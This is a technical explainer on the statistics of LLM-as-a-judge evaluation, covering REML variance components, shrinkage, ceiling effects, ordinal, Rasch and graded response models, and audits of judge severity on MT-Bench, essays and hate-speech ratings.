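Mean squares work well when every cell is full. When cells are missing, the averages for different judges cover different models and items, so the subtractions no longer isolate each effect. The lme4 package instead uses restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which handles incomplete grids. When the grid is complete and none of the mean-square estimates is negative, REML gives the same estimates.

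Ordinary maximum likelihood chooses the variances that make the observed scores most probable. These tend to be too small because the method doesn't account for uncertainty in the overall mean and other fixed effects, which are estimated from the same data. In the MT-Bench table, dividing the judges' sum of squares by five gives 0.324. Dividing by four, to allow for the estimated mean, gives 0.404, and subtracting the interaction's contribution of 0.326/5 = 0.065 leaves 0.339. REML makes this kind of correction, which matters with five judges but hardly at all with 60 items.

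Bates and colleagues explain how the software finds the estimates. It starts with a trial standard deviation for each random effect, relative to the residual's. Given those values, it finds the effects that minimize r², the sum of the squared residuals plus a penalty on the squared size of the effects. It then computes

criterion = C + (n − p) × [1 + log(2πr²/(n − p))]

where n is the number of scores, p is the number of fixed coefficients, and C is a term that grows with the trial standard deviations. Small standard deviations force the effects toward zero and leave a large r². Large ones allow a closer fit but raise C. The software keeps adjusting the trial values until the criterion stops falling.

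### Shrinkage

The penalty on large effects means that lme4's estimate for each judge is closer to zero than the raw difference in means. In a complete table like this one, the software multiplies each judge's raw effect by

V(judge) / [V(judge) + V(judge × model)/5] = 0.339/(0.339 + 0.065) = 0.84

so Gemini's +0.77 becomes +0.65 and GPT's −0.66 becomes −0.56. The reasoning is that an extreme average is partly due to chance, so the best prediction of a judge's severity on new models is less extreme.

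Shrinkage is much stronger when a judge-model combination has few answers. Suppose favouritism has a variance of 0.05 and single scores have a random variance of 1.0. If a judge gives a model 0.40 points too much on average over 15 answers, the multiplier is 0.05/(0.05 + 1/15) = 0.43, and the estimate becomes +0.17. With 60 answers, the multiplier is 0.75 and the estimate becomes +0.30.

Shrinkage protects the evaluator from mistaking noise for bias, but it can also hide a single biased judge among several fair ones. The fair judges make the estimated variance among judges small, which shrinks the biased judge's estimate toward zero as well. The raw and shrunken effects are therefore worth printing side by side.

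### Variance estimates of zero

Because a variance component is estimated from the difference between two mean squares, the estimate can be negative even though a variance can't. Zhu and colleagues got negative estimates for the variation among Gemini's and Claude's answers to the same question, and they followed the usual convention of setting them to zero. They take these zeros to mean that the variation is negligible next to the residual noise, not that it is exactly zero.

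With REML, the variance estimate stops at exactly zero, which statisticians call a singular fit. Bates and colleagues say such fits are common in small and medium-sized data sets with many variance terms, and they designed lme4 to allow them. Small components estimated at zero also explain why the forecast from Messing's pilot was too low when judges rated texts from 1 to 5.

An estimated judge variance of zero is the most misleading case, because the shrinkage multiplier is then also zero and lme4 reports an effect of exactly 0.00 for every judge. An evaluator who sees this should check the raw averages or refit the model with judges as fixed effects, which are not shrunk.

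### Intervals when there are few judges

With only five judges, the estimate of V(judge) is very uncertain, as the earlier table of intervals suggests. For the MT-Bench table, an approximate 95% interval for V(judge), calculated from the mean squares, runs from 0.06 to 3.3, or from 0.24 to 1.8 points as a standard deviation.

Interactions with items are much easier to estimate. In the 54,000-call study that Messing's pilot came from, three judges rated 150 texts, and the variance of the judge × item interaction was 0.155, with an interval of 0.130 to 0.187.

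The analyst can get such intervals with a parametric bootstrap (`bootMer` in lme4), which refits the equation to many simulated sets of scores and records the variances each time. To get a profile interval instead, the analyst fixes one variance at a series of values, refits everything else each time, and keeps the values that fit almost as well as the best one. When Bates and colleagues tried both methods on reaction times from 18 sleep-deprived people, the intervals were mostly similar, though for one correlation their widths differed by 26%. The two methods could differ more with far fewer than 18 judges.

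The bootstrap is least reliable when the variance estimate is close to zero, because the simulated data then contain almost no variation from that source. In the same study of texts, the prompt variance was estimated at 0.000 to three decimals, with an upper limit of 0.018. That limit corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.13 points on a five-point scale, so the analysis doesn't rule out a small effect of wording.

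Bayesian estimation avoids the problem by starting with a prior distribution for each variance and reporting the range of values that the data leave plausible. Messing suggests half-t priors, which cover only positive values and favour small ones without excluding large ones. With three to five judges, the answer depends noticeably on the prior, so the analyst should repeat the fit with a wider prior and report both results.

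The standard likelihood-ratio test needs correcting when it is used to test whether a variance is zero, because it assumes that the estimate could fall on either side of zero, and a variance can't be negative. For a single variance, Stanford AIMS Lab gives the corrected reference distribution, which halves the usual p-value. The lab also recommends judging a term by whether it changes the conclusion. For a team comparing models, a significant judge × model term that leaves every comparison the same matters less than one that reverses a ranking.

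### Which errors cancel in a comparison

A judge's severity shifts every model equally, so it drops out when the same judge scores models X and Y. On a benchmark long enough for noise from individual items to be negligible, the difference between their averages is

X − Y + (judge × X) − (judge × Y)

The two interactions are separate draws, so their variances add up to 2 × V(judge × model).

The same reasoning applies to the rest of the equation. In the next table, K judges use T templates to score both models on the same n items, which are spread equally over D fixed domains. Each model gives one answer per item, and V is the variance of that row's effect.

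| Effect | Variance it adds to one model's average | Variance it adds to the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | V/K | cancels |
| Template | V/T | cancels |
| Judge × template | V/(K·T) | cancels |
| Judge × domain | V/(K·D) | cancels |
| Item | V/n | cancels |
| Judge × item | V/(n·K) | cancels |
| Judge × model | V/K | 2V/K |
| Template × model | V/T | 2V/T |
| Model × item | V/n | 2V/n |
| Residual | V/(n·K·T) | 2V/(n·K·T) |

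Putting the MT-Bench variances into these formulas gives the typical error, as a standard deviation in points, that comes from using a particular sample of judges:

| What the evaluator reports | 1 judge | 3 judges | 5 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model's average | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Difference between two models, same judges | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Difference between two models, different judges for each | 1.15 | 0.67 | 0.52 |

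With one judge, the judge × model interaction alone gives the difference between two models' scores a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. The first two rows are nearly equal only because V(judge) and V(judge × model) happen to be similar in this table. The third row compares scores from two leaderboards that use different judges, so judge severity no longer cancels.

The 0.8 is an average over all ten pairs of models, and the pairs differ widely. Gemini leads Qwen by between 0.00 and 2.72 points depending on the judge, with a standard deviation of 1.25 across judges. For pairs among Gemini, GPT and Claude, the standard deviations range from 0.15 to 0.39. An evaluator who cares about one pair should therefore calculate the difference separately for each judge and check how much it varies. Gemini's lead over GPT averages 0.03 points, with a standard deviation of 0.28 across judges, so the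 order of the top two remains uncertain.

Zhu and colleagues also ran the same five models and judges on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated mental-health support conversations scored from 1 to 5. The same calculation on those averages gives variances of 0.503 for the evaluated model, 0.133 for the judge and 0.178 for the interaction. The variance between models is 2.8 times the interaction variance on MindEval, compared with 1.3 times on MT-Bench. This fits their finding that four of the five judges ranked the models identically on MindEval.

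Cancellation also requires a judge's severity to shift every score by the same number of points. A lenient judge can't add a full point to an answer that already deserves 9.8 out of 10, which is one reason to use non-linear models for scores near the end of a scale.

### Share of one score and share of an average

Software usually reports each variance as a share of the variance of a single score. That share can be a poor guide to what matters in a benchmark result, because averaging reduces some components and leaves others alone. Zhu and colleagues give the figures for Qwen as an evaluated model, with 80 questions, one answer to each and one judge:

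| Component | Variance of one score | Share | Variance of the average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1.530 | 36% | 0.019 | 2% |
| Answer | 0.266 | 6% | 0.003 | 0.3% |
| Judge | 0.947 | 22% | 0.947 | 96% |
| Residual | 1.486 | 35% | 0.019 | 2% |

The judge contributes less than a quarter of the variance of one score but almost all of the variance of the average. Averaging divides the other three components, which add up to 3.28, by 80, but leaves the judge's 0.947 unchanged. Even an average over four questions would reduce the other three to a total of 3.28/4 = 0.82, which is less than the judge's component. For the other four models, the judge's share is 18% to 29% of the variance of one score and 95% to 97% of the variance of the average.

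In a simulation by Messing, the variances for prompt wording, temperature and judge were 0.015 each, compared with 0.04 for items. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals, which use only the variation between items, contained the true average 45% of the time with 20 items and 5% with 2,000.

A component that makes up much of the variance in a single score can also add little error to the average. In Messing's safety data, the judge × item interaction made up 44% of the total variance, but averaging divides this component by both the number of items and the number of judges. With 141 items and three judges, the standard error of the overall safe rate was only 0.014.

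Variances can also mislead because they are in squared points. *MÖVE* reports that the "variance" between its judges was two to four times the variation from rerunning one judge, but it compares standard deviations. The ratios of the variances are about 5 and 17. Giving the standard deviation next to each variance avoids this confusion and puts the result in points on the scale.

The judge variance of 0.947 for Qwen reflects both the judges' general severity and their reactions to Qwen in particular, because Zhu and colleagues fit their equation separately for each evaluated model. The 5-by-5 table makes it possible to separate the two. Claude scores Qwen's answers 1.14 points below the panel's average, of which 0.43 is Claude's general severity and 0.71 is specific to Qwen. Gemini scores them only 0.03 points above the average because its general leniency (+0.77) offsets its interaction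 with Qwen (−0.74).

Zhu and colleagues' judge variances average 0.53 across the five evaluated models, with about 0.32 from severity and 0.21 from interaction. Both components are a little below the earlier estimates because Zhu and colleagues treat the five judges as the complete panel and divide by five. Severity, about three-fifths of what they call judge variance, would cancel when comparing two models that the same judges scored.

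### Checking the fit

The first check is to plot the residuals against the fitted scores. A funnel shape means that some scores are noisier than others, and a sharp diagonal edge means that many scores are at the top or bottom of the scale. Bates and colleagues also recommend quantile plots, which compare the residuals and the estimated effects with a normal distribution. A judge whose estimated effect is far from the line in such a plot is worth examining.

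The equation assumes a single residual variance for all groups, so it also helps to compare the residual variances between groups. On MT-Bench, Zhu and colleagues found that they ranged from 0.564 for GPT's answers to 1.486 for Qwen's. In Messing's safety data, they ranged from 0.001 for specialized advice to 0.033 for sex crimes. With differences this large, error bars based on one pooled variance are too wide for some groups and too narrow for others.

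The analyst can also test the model by simulating many sets of scores from the fitted equation and comparing them with the real scores on a feature that matters, such as the proportion of perfect tens. If the simulated scores often exceed 10, a linear equation describes the data poorly.

The second check is to leave out one judge at a time and repeat the fit. For the MT-Bench table, the results are:

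| Judge left out | V(model) | V(judge) | V(judge × model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.435 | 0.339 | 0.326 |
| Qwen | 0.731 | 0.467 | 0.218 |
| Llama | 0.595 | 0.334 | 0.339 |
| GPT | 0.309 | 0.283 | 0.369 |
| Gemini | 0.272 | 0.219 | 0.352 |
| Claude | 0.268 | 0.393 | 0.349 |

V(judge) ranges from 0.22 to 0.47, so a third decimal place means very little. The interaction variance is steadier, except that it falls by a third without Qwen, the judge whose scores barely differed between models. Removing Qwen also raises V(model) from 0.435 to 0.731, because the remaining judges all give the models widely different scores.

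The last check is to print the signed effects beside every variance:

| Component | Variance | Standard deviation | Signed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.339 | 0.58 | Gemini +0.77, Llama +0.57, Qwen −0.26, Claude −0.43, GPT −0.66 |
| Model | 0.435 | 0.66 | Gemini +0.54, GPT +0.50, Claude +0.40, Llama −0.35, Qwen −1.09 |
| Judge × model | 0.326 | 0.57 | From +1.15 to −0.74, both for Qwen's answers |

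The signs of the effects show which judges are lenient or strict, and the largest effects show where a variance comes from. Qwen's answers account for 58% of the interaction sum of squares. Leaving Qwen out as an evaluated model lowers V(judge × model) from 0.326 to 0.122. The typical error in a one-judge comparison of the other four models is then about 0.5 points instead of 0.8.

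## Scores that are ordinal, pass/fail or bunched near the top

A linear equation such as the lme4 one assumes that a judge's effect adds the same number of points everywhere on the scale, which can't hold near the top. In the MT-Bench table, Gemini gives the three strongest models average scores of 9.88, 9.71 and 9.62, which leaves almost no room to score a better answer higher.

Pass/fail verdicts have the same problem when nearly everything passes. If 47 of 50 answers pass, a rate of 94%, the usual 95% interval runs from 87.4% to 100.6%, although no pass rate can exceed 100%. The variance of a single verdict is p(1 − p), where p is the pass rate, so it falls from 0.25 at a rate of 50% to 0.056 at 94%. The linear equation, however, assumes the same residual variance at every pass rate.

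### How a ceiling creates a false interaction

Statisticians usually analyse pass rates on the logit scale, which converts a rate p to log[p/(1 − p)], the natural log of the odds of passing. A rate of 50% is 0 logits, 73.1% is 1, 95.3% is 3 and 98.2% is 4. The scale has no upper limit, so an effect can keep its full size as the pass rate nears 100%.

In this invented example, a lenient judge adds exactly 3 logits to both models:

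| | Model X | Model Y | X minus Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge | 73.1% (1 logit) | 50.0% (0 logits) | 23.1 points (1 logit) |
| Lenient judge | 98.2% (4 logits) | 95.3% (3 logits) | 2.9 points (1 logit) |

On the logit scale there are only main effects. In percentage points, however, Model X's lead over Model Y shrinks from 23.1 with the stricter judge to 2.9 with the lenient one, and a linear model gives an interaction of 5.0 points in each cell, so the lenient judge appears to favour Y. If the same company made that judge and Model Y, an evaluator could easily mistake this ceiling effect for favouritism.

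A linear model can also show no interaction when there is one on the logit scale. Suppose the strict judge passes 52% of X's answers and 48% of Y's, while the lenient judge passes 98% and 94%. The gap is 4 percentage points for both judges, but in logits it is 0.16 for the strict judge and 1.14 for the lenient one.

Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale. A reversal is stronger evidence of one, because if one judge passes X more often than Y and another passes Y more often than X, the disagreement appears in both percentage points and logits.

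A ceiling on ratings can also reverse the order of two averages. Suppose that, on a scale with no ceiling, Model X's two answers would deserve 8 and 12, and Model Y's would deserve 9 and 10. X is better on average, 10 to 9.5. But if the judge can give at most 10, the recorded averages are 9 for X and 9.5 for Y. Liddell and Kruschke demonstrate such reversals in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, along with false alarms and missed effects. They also warn that there is no sure way to detect these errors from the linear analysis alone.

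Some methodologists reply that decades of studies have found ordinary linear methods robust to ordinal data. Those findings are reassuring about moderate departures from normality, but they don't help with the false interaction above, which is present in the true pass rates and would remain however many answers were graded.

### The ordered logistic model

An ordinal model uses only the order of the scores and estimates the distances between them. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, the paper behind UK AISI's post on judges, use an ordered logistic model. It assumes that each answer has a latent score, a position on an unlimited scale that nobody observes directly. Cutpoints divide that scale into the scores the judge can give:

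latent score = β₀ + β₁ × grader + β₂ × model + β₃[grader, model]

probability of score j or lower = 1/[1 + exp(latent score − cⱼ)]

Here cⱼ is the cutpoint just above score j. In one fit on a scale from 0 to 10, Dubois and colleagues estimated the top four cutpoints at 3.11, 4.71, 5.60 and 6.22. An answer with a latent score of 5.0 would have a 23% chance of a 10, 13% of a 9, 22% of an 8 and 30% of a 7. A score of 6 covers 1.82 units of the latent scale and a score of 9 covers 0.62, so the size of a point on the latent scale varies from score to score. A wide gap between cutpoints may mean that graders tend to stick with that score or that the rubric needs another step there.

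The grader term is effect-coded as +1 for the AI judge and −1 for the human, so the intercept β₀ is the average of the two graders and the gap between them is 2β₁. If β₁ is −0.5, the judge scores one latent unit below the human. In the running example from Dubois and colleagues, a fictional researcher and an AI judge both grade 100 answers, and the judge is stricter. Dubois and colleagues first check that the grader term improves predictions for held-out scores. They then suggest treating the graders as equivalent if the whole interval for the effect lies between about −0.18 and 0.18 logits.

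The β₃ term gives every combination of grader and evaluated model its own coefficient. These coefficients don't have to sum to zero, so a judge's general leniency can be split between β₁ and β₃, and only the prior distributions determine how. A difference of differences avoids this ambiguity because each judge's general leniency cancels. It is Judge A's coefficient for Model A minus its coefficient for Model B, minus the same difference for Judge B.

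A grader × item term works the same way and detects when a grader reads a particular question unusually. In the example, two models each answer four items 25 times. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between graders, is below zero, which suggests serious disagreement, but the grader × item coefficients are close to zero. When Dubois and colleagues remove the grader main effects from the predicted scores, alpha rises substantially, so most of the disagreement came from differences in the graders' overall severity.

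All these examples use simulated data. They show that the method can find biases built into the data, but they are not evidence about real judges. A later version, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, also relies on simulated examples.

The method is available in HiBayES, a Python package for analysing Inspect logs. Its *Skewed Score Analysis* shows how to list the main effects and interactions, set the number of score categories and compare the fit with and without an interaction. Its *Getting Started* warns that the package is still in development. R users can fit similar models with brms, which accepts lme4-style formulas. *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* (Bürkner and Vuorre, 2019) explains brms.

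The logistic model keeps the crossed random effects. Dubois and colleagues' hierarchical version draws each grader's effect from a normal distribution for its type, human or AI, so each estimate shrinks toward the average for that type. The variance components are now in squared logits, and the residual variance is no longer estimated because the logistic curve fixes it at π²/3, or about 3.29.

### The many-facet Rasch model

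The many-facet Rasch model comes from educational testing, where examiners differ in strictness. It also places quality, difficulty and severity on a logit scale, but it compares each score with the one just below it:

log[P(score k)/P(score k − 1)] = quality − difficulty − severity − τₖ

The threshold τₖ is the extra difficulty of reaching score k. If one judge is one logit more severe than another, their odds of giving the higher of two neighbouring scores are 0.37 times the other judge's.

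In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied this model to nine language models that rated social media comments for hate speech. Each judge answered ten survey questions about a comment, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence. To compare the judges with people, Sachdeva and Boudol used 70 comments that each had more than 200 human annotations. They fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from a human-only fit, then estimated the judges' severities and the thresholds. All nine judges were less severe than the median human, which here means they flagged comments more readily.

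Sachdeva and Boudol then added an interaction between judge and survey question. Of the 90 interactions, 30 differed significantly from zero. Chance alone would produce about nine, even at a lenient 10% threshold. All nine judges applied the overall hate speech label more readily than expected, but they were generally stricter than expected about dehumanization, violence and genocide.

They also used a larger set of 5,990 comments to fit a scale from the judges' ratings alone. On the same three severe questions, the thresholds came out in the wrong order. When that happens, at least one middle response is never the most likely one, however hateful the comment. The judges still agreed well on the violence question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.758, even though the scale didn't work as intended. An ordered logistic model would have hidden this fault because it forces its cutpoints into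 order.

### The graded response model

Both models so far assume that judges differ only in severity. Yet some judges, like Qwen on MT-Bench, barely distinguish good answers from bad ones. The graded response model adds a parameter for this, called discrimination:

log[P(score k or higher)/P(score below k)] = discrimination × quality − threshold

Each judge has its own discrimination and thresholds. A judge with a discrimination near zero gives much the same scores whatever the quality of the answer.

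Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, used the model to combine scores from five judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four open-weight models), giving judges with higher discrimination more influence. One test used SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries with expert ratings on four qualities. The combined score had a rank correlation of 0.556 with the expert ratings, compared with 0.521 for a plain average of the judges and 0.555 for Dawid–Skene, an older method that estimates a table of errors for each judge. With random subsets of 50 summaries, the correlations were 0.550, 0.526 and 0.529 respectively, so the advantage over Dawid–Skene appeared mainly when data were scarce.

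These gains are modest and concern ranking. Ahn's model also weights judges using only their scores, so it can give a high weight to a judge that shares the panel's mistakes.

Discrimination can also vary between prompt templates. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges with an original prompt and three slightly altered versions with typing errors, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. Each of the four prompts had its own discrimination and thresholds, but they all shared one quality estimate per answer. Choi and colleagues measured how much the spread of quality within each score category varied between prompts, and counted variation below 10% as acceptable. For the fluency of summaries, the variation was 6% for GPT-4o and 60% for GPT-4o mini.

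The extra flexibility needs more data. On a ten-point scale, a graded response model has ten parameters per judge, or 40 for four judges. A model in which the four judges share cutpoints has only 12 (nine cutpoints and three severity differences). Choi and colleagues point out that if a judge never gives a 1 or a 2, the cutpoints for those scores can't be estimated from the data.

### How the scale changes the variance shares

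Messing fitted the safety verdicts, 94% of which were "safe", with both a linear and a logit model. Each column gives shares of the random-effects variance:

| Component | Linear model | Logit model |
|---|---|---|
| Judge × item | 44.2% | 87.0% |
| Residual | 28.5% | 1.8% |
| Item within hazard category | 17.9% | 7.2% |
| Hazard category | 4.2% | 0.0% |
| Item × template | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Other | 1.2% | 1.2% |

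Judge × item disagreement is the largest component in both columns. If we leave out hazard category and the residual, items come second and item × template third. The order of these three effects supports Messing's conclusion that the ranking holds, but the residual falls from second place to fourth and the hazard category disappears.

The logit figure is so high because small differences in probability near 0% or 100% become large differences in logits. If the fixed residual of 3.29 is 1.8% of the total, the judge × item variance is about 159, which is a standard deviation of nearly 13 logits. A shift that large turns a 50% chance of "safe" into near certainty. The variance is probably this large because judges give the same verdict on almost every repeat, including on the few items where they disagree with one another.

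In Messing's data on pairwise comparisons, where judges chose between two texts, the choice of scale affected some variance shares much more than others. The judge × item share was 37.8% in the linear model and 37.5% in the logit model, but the item share rose from 16.7% to 33.0%. Variance shares therefore need to be reported with their scale, and shares from benchmarks with different pass rates aren't directly comparable.

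Messing kept the linear model as the main one because its variances are in units of probability and can be used directly in the formulas for planning a larger study. Messing considers it adequate for pass rates between 30% and 70% and recommends a logit check at more extreme rates. The logit check matters for the safety data because the simulations that support the planning formulas did not cover rates above 90%.

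### Should the data fit the model?

Users of these models disagree about what to do when the data don't fit. Sachdeva and Boudol take the traditional Rasch position that the data should fit the model. On this view, poor fit points to a fault in the questions, the judges or the definition of what is being measured, and the remedy is to repair the instrument, for example by merging response categories that judges can't use in the intended order.

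Their reason is that the Rasch equation makes comparisons independent of the judge. The difference between two answers is the same number of logits whoever grades them, and each judge has a single severity. Neither is true once discrimination varies between judges. Suppose Judge A has a discrimination of 2, Judge B has 0.5, and both have a threshold of zero. A has an 88% chance of passing an answer with a quality of +1, and B has a 62% chance. At a quality of −1, the chances are 12% and 38%. A is more lenient than B on good answers and stricter on bad ones, so neither judge is stricter across all answers.

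Choi and colleagues disagree, calling equal discrimination restrictive when prompts differ in sensitivity. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, also prefer to extend the model. They combine a Rasch equation for ratings with a model of pairwise choices, and add terms for a judge's favouritism toward its own model family, answer position and answer length. If real judges differ in these ways, omitting the terms biases the estimates of model quality.

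In practice the two sides often fit similar equations. Sachdeva and Boudol add interactions too, but they use them to locate a fault rather than to adjust the final scores. The better choice depends on what the evaluator can change. If a team is still writing its rubric, it should treat misfit as a reason to revise the rubric. Once the scores are collected, the team can only model the differences, and with a flexible enough model it can mistake real differences in quality for quirks of the judges.

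Misfit, the gap between ratings and a model's predictions, can also be useful. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate Rasch models to the human ratings in SummEval and to ratings by 17 open-weight judges. It counted a case as hard for a group of raters if its misfit was above that group's median, so about half of all cases count as hard. When raters scored consistency with the source article, 74.7% of cases were hard for the AI judges and 50.8% for people. When they scored coherence, the figures were 34.8% and 57.3%. Given this pattern, a team could send factual checks to human reviewers first.

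### Choosing a model and returning to score points

These starting points follow from the evidence above:

| Scores | Model to start with |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail, with rates between 30% and 70% | Linear |
| Pass/fail, with any important rate outside that range | Logistic (`glmer` in lme4) |
| Ratings mostly in the middle of a long scale | Linear, with an ordinal model as a check |
| Ratings near one end, or on a scale with few categories | Ordered logistic |
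| Ratings from judges who spread their scores differently | Graded response, if each judge has many scores in most categories |
| Ratings from a pilot meant to improve the rubric | Many-facet Rasch |

The 30% to 70% range should apply to each combination of judge and evaluated model, because an overall pass rate of 60% can include one combination at 97%. If a judge passes every answer from one model, the ordinary fixed-effect estimate for that combination is infinite in logits. A random effect or a prior distribution keeps it finite.

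A team unsure whether to use a linear or an ordinal model can fit both. Katoch and colleagues note that fitting such a model takes very little computing compared with a single round of judging. If both give the same answer in score points, the linear result is easier to explain. If an interaction appears only in the linear model and the scores are near the ceiling, the team should not report it as favouritism.

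A statistical model can't recover differences that the judge never recorded. If two evaluated models both receive a ten on every item, the team needs harder items or direct comparisons between answers to tell them apart. In Messing's simulations, the rank correlation between pass/fail scores and true quality was 0.60 when half the items belonged to the category of interest, and 0.06 when only 0.05% did. With direct comparisons, the correlation was still about 0.73 at 0.05%.

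Readers of a benchmark need results in points or percentages. For ratings, the analyst uses the fitted model to predict the chance of each score, multiplies each score by its chance and adds up the products. With the cutpoints from Dubois and colleagues, a judge who is one latent unit more lenient has these effects:

| Latent score of the answer | Expected score | With the more lenient judge | Difference |
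|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.47 | 5.20 | +0.73 |
| 3 | 6.52 | 7.22 | +0.70 |
| 5 | 7.99 | 8.76 | +0.77 |
| 7 | 9.37 | 9.73 | +0.36 |
| 8 | 9.73 | 9.89 | +0.16 |

The analyst should make this conversion for every answer and then average the results, because converting the average latent score gives a different number. If half the answers have a latent score of 0 and half have a latent score of 8, the lenient judge adds 0.45 points on average. Converting the average latent score of 4 would give 0.77 points instead.

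With random judge effects, a typical judge's pass rate can differ from the average over all judges, so the analyst should state which one they are reporting. Suppose a typical judge passes 94% of a model's answers and judges vary with a standard deviation of one logit. The average pass rate over all such judges is then about 91%, because strict judges lower the rate by more than lenient ones can raise it.

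## Finding strict and lenient judges

To measure a judge's severity, an evaluator chooses a reference, such as human scores, has the judge score the same answers, and averages the differences. The evaluator then calculates an uncertainty interval for that average and checks whether the shift is the same for every answer. A judge that takes 50 points off every answer and a judge that takes 500 points off one answer in ten have the same average severity, but only the first can be corrected by adding 50 points to every score.

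### An audit of 12 judges

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, followed this procedure with 12 models and 2,377 student essays. Of these, 977 were Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which gives up to 200 points for each of five competencies. The other 1,400 were English essays from the public ASAP collection. Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Each judge scored every essay three times, except Claude Sonnet 4, which became unavailable before the English round and left 11 judges for those essays.

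On the Portuguese essays, the average differences from the human scores were:

| Judge | Compared with human scores | Compared with the panel's average | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | +118 | 0.50 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | +65 | 0.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | +48 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 32B | −55 | +33 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | +32 | 0.51 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | +25 | 0.51 |
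| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | −13 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | −39 | 0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | −49 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | −59 | 0.56 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | −60 | 0.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | −101 | 0.53 |

The most lenient and the strictest judge are 219 points apart, with a 95% interval of 212 to 226. The correlations do not reveal this gap, since they all lie between 0.47 and 0.56. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have the same correlation, 0.53, but their average scores differ by 149 points.

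Each average difference from the human scores has a 95% interval of about 10 points either side. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the root mean squared error is 243 points and the average difference is −189, so the differences on single essays have a standard deviation of √(243² − 189²) = 153. The sample size is the number of essays, 977, not the number of scores. Dividing 153 by √977 gives a standard error of 4.9 points and an interval of about −199 to −179. Sunkavalli also treated essays as the unit, computing intervals by resampling whole essays.

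### The reference

The second column of the table uses the human scores as its zero, and the third uses the average of the 12 judges. Five judges, from Nova 2 Lite to Nova Pro, are strict relative to the human scores but lenient relative to the judges' average. Changing the reference moves every judge by the same 88 points, so the order and the 219-point spread don't change.

Anyone who reports that a judge is strict therefore has to name the reference and describe its quality. Sunkavalli's Portuguese scores came from websites where students submit practice essays, and the data contain only one score per essay, with no record of who marked it. If those markers were lenient, all 12 judges would look stricter than they are.

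With many human raters, an evaluator can also see where a judge falls within the human range. Sachdeva and Boudol did this for hate speech ratings, where a less severe judge flags comments more readily. Across a larger set of 33 models, severity had a correlation of 0.52 with a general capability index, so more capable models tended to flag fewer comments. Models from the same company could still differ greatly in severity.

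Two trained human raters scored each English essay, and their averages differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range. The gap between the strictest and most lenient of the 11 judges was 15% to 33% of the range, depending on the essay set. Because this gap grows with the number of raters, Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the standard deviation for the judges was still 8 to 15 times that for the humans.

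A judge's severity on one set of essays poorly predicts its severity on another. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge on the Portuguese essays, but on the English essays its scores averaged 19% of the scoring range below the human raters' scores. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the strictest judge in English, at 31% below. The judges' order of severity also depended on the rubric's wording, though much less for the Portuguese essays than for the English ones.

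AI judges are not always stricter than people. In *Can AI grade your essays?* (2024), GPT models gave higher average ratings than teachers on every criterion. LLaMA 3's averages were close to the teachers', but its ratings clustered around the middle of the scale. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, found that AI scores for Estonian trial exams tended to fall within the range of the human scores. An evaluator has to measure severity for the specific judge, rubric and answers in use.

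### Severity and the variance of a score

Sunkavalli also divided the variance of the Portuguese scores into components:

| Component | Variance | Share | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay, within its question | 13,716 | 56.7% | 117 points |
| Judge | 4,048 | 16.7% | 64 points |
| Judge × essay | 3,471 | 14.3% | 59 points |
| Repeat call | 1,877 | 7.8% | 43 points |
| Essay question | 836 | 3.5% | 29 points |
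| Judge × essay question | 245 | 1.0% | 16 points |

The 16.7% share depends partly on Sunkavalli's choice of essays, which deliberately covered the range of human scores. A different mix could make the essay component larger or smaller and change every other share. The standard deviation of 64 points carries over more easily to another sample of similar essays.

Judges differed almost as much in their reactions to particular essays (59 points) as in their general severity (64 points), and repeating the calls did little to reduce either difference. Nine of the judges needed only one call to reach 0.80 on dependability, which measures how well a judge's score would reproduce on a rerun, and the other three needed two. At least 38% of the variation between repeats came from the temperature setting. Setting the temperature to zero made strict judges more consistent but no less strict, since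 no judge's average changed by more than 9 points.

### Rankings of judges, and halo

Two of Sunkavalli's hypotheses did not hold up. One was that severity distorts the choice of judge. Evaluators often rank candidate judges by weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalizes large disagreements more heavily. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half the essays, subtracted it from the scores on the other half, and ranked the judges before and after this adjustment.

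Sixteen of the 66 pairs of judges changed order after the severity correction, but the largest reversal was only 0.029 on the kappa scale. When Sunkavalli shuffled the corrections among the judges at random, the threshold for a significant reversal was 0.107. The test found no evidence that correcting for severity changes which judge agrees best with people, though it could have missed reversals smaller than about 0.11. It did not examine whether severity affects rankings of the models being graded.

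The other hypothesis concerned halo, where a grader's overall impression of an answer influences all of its sub-scores. Sunkavalli measured halo as the correlation between the five sub-scores' residuals, after removing the effects of essay quality, judge severity and the difficulty of each competency. The judges averaged 0.264 and the trained human raters 0.148, a difference of 0.116, which is just above the pre-registered margin of 0.10. But the judges graded Portuguese essays while the humans graded English ones, with different rubrics.

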